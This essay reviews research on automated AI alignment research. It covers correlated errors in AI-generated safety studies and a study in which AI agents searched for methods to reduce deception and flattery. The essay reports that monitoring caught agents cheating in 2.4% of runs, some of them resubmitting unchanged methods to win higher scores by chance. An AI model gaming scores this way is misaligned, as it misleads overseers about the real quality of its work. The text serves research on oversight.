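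Their argument starts from the fact that developers can't release a powerful system into a dangerous situation just to see how it behaves. They have to rely on indirect measures, such as tests of honesty, and judge how well these predict the system's behaviour in the real world. Then they have to combine many such studies into one estimate of the risk. People do both unreliably, so training agents on human approval will teach the agents to repeat people's mistakes.

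Combining the studies goes wrong when their errors are correlated. Imagine that a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that ten studies each have a two-thirds chance of exposing a dangerous system and never raise a false alarm. If all ten find nothing and their errors are independent, the probability that the system is dangerous falls to

(1/3)¹⁰ / (1 + (1/3)¹⁰), or about 1 in 59,000.

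If there is also a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption that would make them find no problem in any system, a dangerous system would pass all ten at least 10% of the time. The probability that the system is dangerous after passing all ten is then about 0.1/1.1, or 1 in 11. A thousand more studies with the same assumption would not lower that probability, just as adding judges who share a bias does not remove the bias.

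Bowkis and colleagues expect correlated errors to be a worse problem with AI agents than with human researchers, though humans make them too. Physicists, for example, believed for decades in an "aether" that carried light waves. Copies of one model have the same training and so tend to make the same mistakes. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully. Training them to satisfy human reviewers removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Some of their mistakes may be ones that no human colleague would make, so a reviewer wouldn't think to look for them. For example, when preparing a secret test of an AI system, an agent might give the file a name that reveals to the system that it is being tested.

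Later experiments showed physicists that they were wrong about the aether. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

The argument about correlation is convincing and follows from simple arithmetic, but how strongly the errors of AI-generated studies are correlated is an open question. It is also unclear that errors must be more correlated in machine research than in human research. A company could use models from different developers or pay people to challenge the shared assumptions, but these measures would help only to the extent that the models and people make different mistakes.

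The best reply so far covers only part of the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) accept that automated research can be dangerous where success depends on flawed human judgement. They point out that many failures, such as deception and flattery, already have public tests, so success can be measured by test scores instead. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods to reduce ten such failures in small models.

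For each failure, Chen and colleagues withheld one test from the agents. The top-ranked method improved on the untrained model on this test for all ten failures. The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed any. That comparison favoured the agents, who made about 150 scored attempts per failure and could revise their methods after seeing the scores, while the researchers had one attempt each. Monitoring caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

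A hidden test is a good defence against methods that work only on the tests the agents can see. But it can't reveal an assumption that every test shares, for instance that a model which is honest in short test conversations will also be honest when it has something to gain. People still have to judge whether the tests measure the right thing, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about that judgement. Their claim is about future systems and tasks without good tests, so success on ten measurable failures doesn't refute it.

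Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to study the harder cases. Researchers could give agents the notes and intermediate results of a finished project they have never seen, and check whether the agents reach the conclusion that later work supported. They could also use questions that a specialist can settle but a non-specialist can't, and test which methods help the non-specialist judge correctly. Either test would provide the independent criterion that *TASTE* lacks, but only for questions that somebody has already answered.
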